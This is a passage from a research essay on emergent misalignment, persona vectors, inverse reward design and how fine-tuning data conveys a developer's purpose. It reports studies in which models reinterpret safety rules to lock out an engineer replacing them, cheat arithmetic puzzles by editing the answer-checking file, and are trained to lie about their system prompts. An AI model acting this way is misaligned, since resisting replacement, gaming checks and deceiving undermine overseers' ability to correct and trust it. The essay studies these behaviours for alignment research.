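Persona vectors are a simpler tool that needs no dictionary. Each is a direction inside the model for one trait, such as evil or flattery, which a developer can extract automatically from a description of the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), measuring how far a training example departs from the model's usual state along this vector can flag examples likely to change the model's character, including some that language models miss when they screen the text. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that in Chen and colleagues' work, even training on maths problems with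 invalid solutions made models more evil by this measure.

Some researchers doubt that the internal evidence shows a simple change of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. When asked to answer a questionnaire as a range of different people, models trained on harmful data gave more extreme answers and used the middle of the scale less. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of a difference in response length. Quick recovery is therefore weaker evidence that models switch between ready-made characters than it first appeared.

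### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model may also learn something general from narrow data because it already has a feature for it. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment in reasoning models that had received only a score for each wrong answer, with no written examples to copy. A score carries very little information, so they concluded that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) points to the finding, mentioned earlier, that the general solution is also more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

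A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model can make a reckless answer likelier through a general feature, which is active on every question with strength $c$, or through a narrow one, which is active with strength 1 on questions about money and is silent otherwise. With adjustable weights $g$ and $n$, the score of a reckless answer to a question about money is

$$z = c\,g + n$$

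Gradient descent changes $g$ by $c$ times as much as $n$. Starting from zero, the general feature ends up contributing $c^2$ for every 1 from the narrow feature. On a question about something else, only the general part remains, and its share of the learned effect is

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + 1}$$

Half of the effect carries over to other subjects if $c = 1$, and 90% does if $c = 3$. Every training example is about money, so the loss doesn't favour the narrow feature, and whichever feature was stronger before training accounts for most of the effect.

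People do nearly the opposite when they learn from examples. By the size principle, a person who sees 6,000 pieces of bad financial advice and nothing else has reason to suspect that the badness is specific to finance, whereas in the toy model the uniformity of the sample has no effect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a training setting that would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using 29 learning-rate schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at the same or lower training loss. They tried only one model and one dataset this way, and changing the schedule may be too weak to reach a different solution. Zhao and colleagues did get narrow behaviour from the same kind of data, but they had to explicitly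 penalise changes elsewhere.

If spread depends on which features are available in a model, it should also depend on when the model's pre-training stopped. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* fine-tuned different checkpoints (copies saved during a single pre-training run) on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions and others became slightly less likely, with the effect changing direction repeatedly over the run. The study measured the probabilities of fixed answer choices, which may not match what the models would write freely.

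Other abilities also appeared and disappeared during pre-training. One model read about 90 harmless facts from Hitler's life in its prompt and then answered questions about him. Late in pre-training, its accuracy at naming him was fairly steady at around 90%, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The researchers conjecture that the representations behind such generalization break and recover as pre-training continues, which would also explain the insecure-code results. Every checkpoint gets the same evidence about the code's author, but checkpoints would differ in whether they can connect flawed code with a kind of person. The result of an experiment on one finished model may therefore depend partly on when its developer stopped training it.

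### A character or a developer

Most of these internal studies look for a representation of the speaker. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) isolates it in a Qwen model by running the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, the difference in hidden states reflects how the prompt described the speaker.

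Nadaf removed the resulting directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the model fine-tuned without the directions also failed to learn to give the bad advice. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, which would mean it had no learned bad behaviour that could spread.

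The same study compares insecure code with its educational version at the very first step of training. Let $M(\theta)$ be how strongly the model prefers misaligned to aligned answers on unrelated questions, and let $u$ be the direction of the first step. Then

$$R = \nabla M(\theta_0) \cdot u$$

is how steeply that step pushes towards misalignment. The push was greater for insecure code than for the same code with an educational request, but only by about 7% of what the two had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. After full training, the educational models were if anything the more misaligned, at 4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%. So the request does change what the first step teaches, by a small amount that made no visible difference to how this model behaved.

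Nadaf interprets the directions as the model's estimate of who the author is. The method varies only the description of the speaker, so "author" here means the contractor who wrote the flawed code, and the method can't detect any estimate the model makes of who collected the code or why.

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, for instance that they are incapable. Models trained on these reactions then favoured the same belief in other kinds of situations. The size of the shift varied with how the training sentences were presented. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a man called Sam,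 and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The models learned the sentences about equally well in each case, so differences in how well they learned them don't explain the gap.

Training on Sam's thoughts also changed the models' predictions about Sam more than their own choices, which suggests that they partly distinguished Sam's reactions from their own. The worksheet provides an innocent reason for the sentences, much as a security class does for insecure code. But it also changes the format and means that the sentences are not the model's own reply, and half of the effect still remained.

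Fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's hidden states that an outside observer can interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent that could compare hidden states before and after training worked out the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models it examined. The agent's ability to infer this aim doesn't mean that the fine-tuned model represents anyone as having had it.

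To find out whether a model represents the developer, researchers could build a second contrast in the same way as Nadaf's, keeping the speaker and the response fixed and changing only the account of why a company collected the response. They could use the two copies from the experiment proposed earlier, with the contractor's insecure code and two sets of company documents. They would first check that the new direction differs from the one for a reckless speaker and that it is active while the model trains on the code. Finding the direction with a probe would not show that it influences the model, because Kwon found models that represented what a sender wanted without it affecting their behaviour. Researchers would also have to remove the direction during training and see whether misbehaviour then spreads equally far in both copies. Each model should still write flawed code, and removing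 a random direction should not change the difference between the copies. If removing the speaker direction eliminates that difference just as well, the documents probably worked by changing how the model represents the contractor.

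## What this means for specifying objectives through data

Nobody has yet shown that fine-tuning makes a language model represent its developer's purpose, but engineers can design a learner to represent that purpose. Robotics researchers were working on such learners before chat assistants became common. Their algorithms treat a person's input, whether a score, a demonstration or a push, as evidence of what the person wants. To build these algorithms, the researchers had to write down assumptions that developers usually leave unstated when they fine-tune models.

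### A reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to travel to a target. She gives it a reward function, a rule that scores each kind of place the robot might be in. Reaching the target earns points, and dirt paths score better than grass. The robot does well in tests on lawns and paths, but later it encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function as written may drive into it.

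Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as an observation about what she wants. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down, $w^*$ the weights that would express her real wishes, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. For a route $\xi$, the vector $\phi(\xi)$ records features such as the number of grass squares, so $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$ is the route's true value to her. The method assumes that Alice tends to write a function that makes the robot behave well in $\tilde M$:

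$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ describes the routes the robot would take if it pursued $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

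Suppose the robot considers two versions of Alice's wishes, identical except that crossing lava loses 100 points in one and none in the other. No route in $\tilde M$ crosses lava, so any function Alice might have written leads to routes that score the same under both versions. The function she did write is therefore equally likely under both, and it leaves the robot as unsure about lava as before. A cautious robot can then choose the route with the best worst case over the plausible weights, which goes round the lava.

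Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward function literally. The method also helped when the robot had no label for lava and received only raw sensor readings, although it did worse if a classifier had first sorted those readings into dirt, grass and target. The drawback is that a robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will be important for robots to use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

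In the shop example, the refund conversations correspond to Alice's function and the refund desk to her map. A learner of this kind would conclude that the conversations don't show how to explain a router, and would ask for guidance. A learner that assumed its teacher was careful would instead conclude that the teacher had left routers out on purpose.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate function for each environment, instead of one that has to work everywhere. If the functions are independent once the true reward is fixed, the robot can combine $N$ of them by multiplying:

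$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, \tilde M_i)$$

Developers already assemble fine-tuning data in chunks with different purposes. If they recorded which situations each chunk was for, they would supply the equivalent of $\tilde M_i$, which the examples alone don't contain.

### What else the person could have done

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same reasoning to many other signals. They treat each one as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $C$, and use a grounding function $\psi$ to translate every option into something the robot would do. If $r$ is the reward the person has in mind, then

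$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C}\exp\big(\beta\,r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The off switch is a good example because it seems to carry so little information. A person watching a robot can press the switch, which means "stop here", or do nothing, which means "carry on as planned". Suppose the robot is about to cross a rug, and stopping is worth 0. If the owner minds, carrying on is worth −2, and with $\beta = 1$ the owner presses the switch 88% of the time. If the owner doesn't mind, carrying on is worth 1, and the owner presses it 27% of the time. One press therefore multiplies the odds that the owner minds by 3.3. For a more careful owner, with $\beta = 3$, the factor is 21.

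The same formula explains why a robot told "Do not go into the water" shouldn't just stand still. Standing still obeys the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have told the robot to stand still. Jeon and colleagues show that their model is equivalent to Rational Speech Acts when applied to language. Their model also covers information that people reveal unintentionally. For example, a carpet with no footprints in a busy house suggests that the people who live there walk around it.

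For a fine-tuning dataset, $C$ would be all the datasets the developer could have used, and $\psi$ would map each one to the behaviour of a model trained on it. If the refund archive was the only data the shop had, $C$ has one member. The fraction then equals 1 whatever the shop wants, so the choice of data is no evidence of what it wants. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about which options the person had.

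They also suggest learning from which kind of signal a person chooses to give. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen not to correct it or explain the problem. By the same reasoning, a developer who collects 1,000 examples instead of writing one sentence may want something that is hard to put into a sentence, or may just have already had the examples.

### Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher

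*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows why a learner can go wrong if it always assumes somebody is teaching it, even though this assumption lets it learn the most from a good teacher. In the paper's example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on grass is allowed. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person who is just walking there takes each equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

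Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot initially thought that grass was equally likely to be banned or allowed. A robot that assumes the person is walking as usual now gives a ban a probability of 2/3, while a robot that assumes the person is teaching is certain of it. If the person is actually walking as usual, the second robot will be wrongly certain of a ban on half of the occasions when grass is allowed. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary walker is a milder error, because it only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

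Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. Let $H_0$ be a person who just does the task and $R_0$ a robot that responds to such a person in the best way. Let $H_1$ be a person who adapts to $R_0$ in order to teach it, and $R_1$ a robot that responds in the best way to $H_1$. Then

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$$

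The first step holds because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, and the second because teaching $R_0$ does at least as well as ignoring it. The third holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so the pair that ranks last is the one where the robot assumes the human is teaching when the human is not.

They then tested both robots on Ho and colleagues' recordings of 60 people crossing coloured tiles, some of whom were trying to teach. Each of three colours could be safe or carry a penalty, and the robot had to work out which. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with the teachers, though that difference could be due to chance.

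Part of the reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The model of a teacher was the better description of only 70% of them. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. The mixture isn't the whole explanation, because at 90% the robot that assumed teaching would still have been more accurate than the literal one. A more accurate model of the teachers also didn't help. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations in which the model that better predicts people's actions is worse for inferring their goals. That model gives the true set of goals a probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% for the other model.

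So a developer and a model need to share an assumption about how the data came about. The riskier mistake is to treat an archive as deliberate teaching, much as models at first took Literal Lisa's omissions to be helpful. The proof doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning because it requires a learner that responds optimally to its model of the person, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. But a developer can easily try telling the model how the data came about, by writing "these are all the refund desk's conversations from last spring" or "we chose these to show how long an answer should be", whichever is true.

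### Rules and the reasons for them

AI companies disagree about what a developer should write when putting its assumptions into words. Li and colleagues trace some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution to the choice between clear rules and cultivated judgement. The argument for judgement is that if a model understands why a rule exists, it can work out what to do where no rule applies. Those who favour rules argue that values are vague enough for a model to interpret them to justify almost anything, while a longer list of rules covers more cases.

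Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second added the reasons for each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on documents about one of the specs and then on matching conversations, with the same number of tokens in every case. They then ran the test in which a model handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced.

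Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found a pattern they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. For example, a model with a rule about protecting confidential data might conclude that the rule requires it to lock out the engineer who is about to replace it.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
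|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Because the two longer specs were equal in length, the amount of text can't explain why reasons did better than subrules. A more likely explanation is that a bare rule, like the refund data, is consistent with several purposes. A reason can provide evidence against many bad interpretations at once, including some its author never imagined, while each subrule excludes only one.

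The advantage of reasons is clear on Qwen2.5 but only two points on Qwen3, where there was little misuse left to remove. The email test may also favour reasons, because it puts the model in a situation where twisting its rules could help it keep its job, and gives it many opportunities to do so. For a rule about date formats, a list of subrules might well work better than an explanation of why the format matters.

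### A dataset of terse code reviews

Suppose a software company wants a model to review its programmers' code. It has 2,000 reviews by senior engineers, most of them under fifteen words, such as "Off by one on line 40." The engineers were writing to experienced colleagues who had dozens of reviews to read each day. The company wants the model to be brief with readers like these and to explain more when a programmer needs it.

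Before training, the developer can list other readings that fit all 2,000 reviews, and find an example that would be unlikely under each.

| Another reading of the reviews | An example that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Be brief about everything | An engineer asks how two database designs compare and gets a full page |
| Mention only the worst fault | A short review lists four faults |
| Treat every author as an expert | A review of a trainee's code explains each fault |
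| Look down on the authors | A short review points out a good decision |
| Match the length of the code | A 900-line change gets a ten-word review |

As with the refund data, more examples of the old kind would not help. If a patient review of a trainee's code is nine times as likely under the intended reading as under "treat every author as an expert", two such reviews change the odds by a factor of 81 in favour of the intended reading, though gradient descent will need more than two. In the experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, repeating the clean examples reduced unwanted behaviour even when only 1% of the data was clean. Those examples separated a wanted habit from an unwanted one, which is slightly different from distinguishing two readings of the data, so the 1% figure is only a starting point.

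They also found that mistakenly putting unwanted responses among the clean examples did a lot of damage, while the reverse mistake did little. The developer should therefore spend most of the checking time on the few contrasting reviews. The clean examples also had to show the wanted habit. When that habit was answering in French, training with clean answers in English left the model answering in French about as often as before. A patient review for a trainee should therefore be as accurate as the terse ones, or the model may learn patience and lose accuracy.

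Varying the context around the examples also helps. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused tools and more varied system prompts to Anthropic's harmlessness training, while leaving the users' messages unchanged. The models then improved faster on tests that tempted them to misbehave, even though no task required the tools.

Next, the developer states why the examples look the way they do and when the model should act differently: "These reviews are short because their authors are experienced and read forty a day. Explain more to anyone who is still learning." Wording this explanation in many different ways, or putting it in separate documents, makes it harder for one phrase to become a trigger for the behavior.

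To find out whether the statement does anything, the company has to train matched versions of the model on the same reviews in the same order:

- The first version has the reviews and no explanation.
- The second has the true purpose.
- The third has an irrelevant notice of the same length. Changing a training prompt also changes how far training differs from testing, which can alter the results by itself, as *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* points out.
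- The fourth has a different reason for the same short reviews, for instance that the company's software cuts comments off after fifteen words.

Before training, the developer should check that the reviews are about equally predictable to the second and fourth versions. If these two then behave differently where no software cuts anything off, the difference is unlikely to come from how surprising the reviews were. If documents state the purpose, the developer also needs a version trained on the documents without the reviews, because documents can change a model on their own.

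The comparison needs enough test questions. If two versions each answer 400 questions and give a full explanation about half the time, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is unlikely to be luck in the sampling. It could still be luck in the training, as the differences between models inoculated in the same way against the Hitler data suggest, so each version needs several training runs.

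The last step is to test each version with neutral prompts, prompts like those in training, and prompts with the opposite meaning. The table shows what to expect from a model that learned the purpose, one that associates brevity with the wording of the notice, and one that has become brief on all prompts.

| Text added at test time | Learned the purpose | Tied to the wording | Brief everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
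| None, and a parent asks about a child's first program | Explains | Explains | Brief |
| "The authors are experienced and read forty reviews a day." | Brief | Brief | Brief |
| "The authors are not experienced and read one review a day." | Explains | Brief | Brief |
| "Everyone here has done this for decades and is in a hurry." | Brief | Explains | Brief |

The third row matters most because inoculated models have reacted to a prompt's words even when the prompt meant the opposite. The fourth row is there because a model could pass the third just by reacting to "not", without having learned anything about experience or hurry.

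### Stated purposes that are not true

Suppose 300 of the reviews are accurate but insulting. The company wants to keep the accuracy without the insults, so it doesn't want to throw the reviews away. It could put a sentence before each one saying that the author had asked for a brutal review. This would be inoculation, and it might work, but the added sentences would be false.

Many inoculation prompts are instructions, which can't be true or false. Others are claims about what somebody wants or finds acceptable, and the developer may know these claims are wrong. The reasons for using them anyway are mostly practical. Anthropic notes that it can be difficult or expensive to improve oversight so that training no longer rewards bad behaviour. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, one of the method's inventors is surprised by how simple the successful prompts were. Developers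 of leading models already rely on inoculation. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against misaligned generalization in Claude Mythos Preview.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows both the benefit and the drawback. Two Qwen models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and could cheat by changing the file that checked their answers. During reinforcement learning, a line in the prompt hinted at the loophole, and the models cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the line, the cheating almost disappeared. The developer gets a model that behaves well in ordinary use but has had a lot of practice at cheating, and similar wording may be enough to make it cheat again.

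False framings may also make later instructions less clear. In the forum discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, one participant worries that prompts that misdescribe the training data could teach a model to ignore system prompts. If a prompt asks for cheating and the response is honest, the model learns that it need not do what the prompt asks. The dilution experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues are some evidence for this, since their models obeyed a request less often after training on responses that ignored it. The participant advises avoiding such mismatches as far as possible and labeling examples at least roughly as malicious or not.

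A longer-term worry is that AIs may not trust what developers tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* discusses AIs that companies may one day want to make deals with, for instance by offering them something in return for cooperation. An AI that cannot tell whether people are lying to it might reasonably doubt that such an offer was genuine. Papers about inoculation are public and will presumably end up in pre-training data, so future models may learn that developers sometimes call bad behaviour acceptable when they don't mean it.

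A simple case shows how much false statements reduce a developer's credibility. Suppose a developer writes "this shortcut is fine here" whenever it is true, and also half the time when it is false. The statement only doubles the odds that the shortcut is fine. If the developer wrote it just 1% of the time when it was false, it would multiply the odds by 100. Falsely stating the purpose of one dataset therefore makes true statements of purpose in others less informative, at least for a model that can't tell them apart.

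A developer might avoid this by keeping honest contexts separate from the rest. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies choose a particular string of text and commit to being honest with AIs whenever they have presented that string outside pre-training. Companies would also list the situations in which honest negotiation could be valuable, and avoid deceiving AIs in those or very similar situations. Finnveden argues that some deception elsewhere can be morally acceptable and need not ruin a company's credibility. That argument concerns deception used to check that AIs keep their side of a deal, so it applies to training prompts only by analogy. Forethought adds that a policy works only if the AI believes the company has adopted it. An early policy would leave a public record that later models could read, but a model might suspect that the company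 had faked it.

The trained responses can be untrue too. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. The model could learn to say that it doesn't know what the prompt is, or that it can't reveal it. Both responses keep the prompt confidential, but Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first will produce a character more willing to lie. They don't report an experiment testing this, though one would be easy to run.

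Some methods don't need a false statement. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training data with how it was evaluated, so that a model can learn what weak and strong evaluation each reward and then act as it would under the stronger kind. It reports two deliberately small experiments. *Inoculate everything all of pretraining and RL* proposes adding notes on the data's context, source and possible biases throughout training. Gradient routing uses no explanation and instead sends the updates from flagged examples into extra parameters, which the developer deletes before release. In the comparison in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, models trained with gradient routing showed less of the unwanted trait than models trained with inoculation, but two of the three also kept less of the wanted trait.

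Accurately describing a flaw in the training data may work as well as falsely saying that someone requested it. A prompt that only said the model's code often had a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment, and in the restaurant experiment an accurate statement about the reviews worked better than an order. For the 300 insulting reviews, the company could write "this review is accurate but ruder than we want." That makes the insults more predictable without claiming that anyone asked for them. The description could still become a trigger, so the company should compare it with "the author asked for a brutal review" on the same 300 examples, testing both with prompts that mention rudeness and prompts that forbid it.
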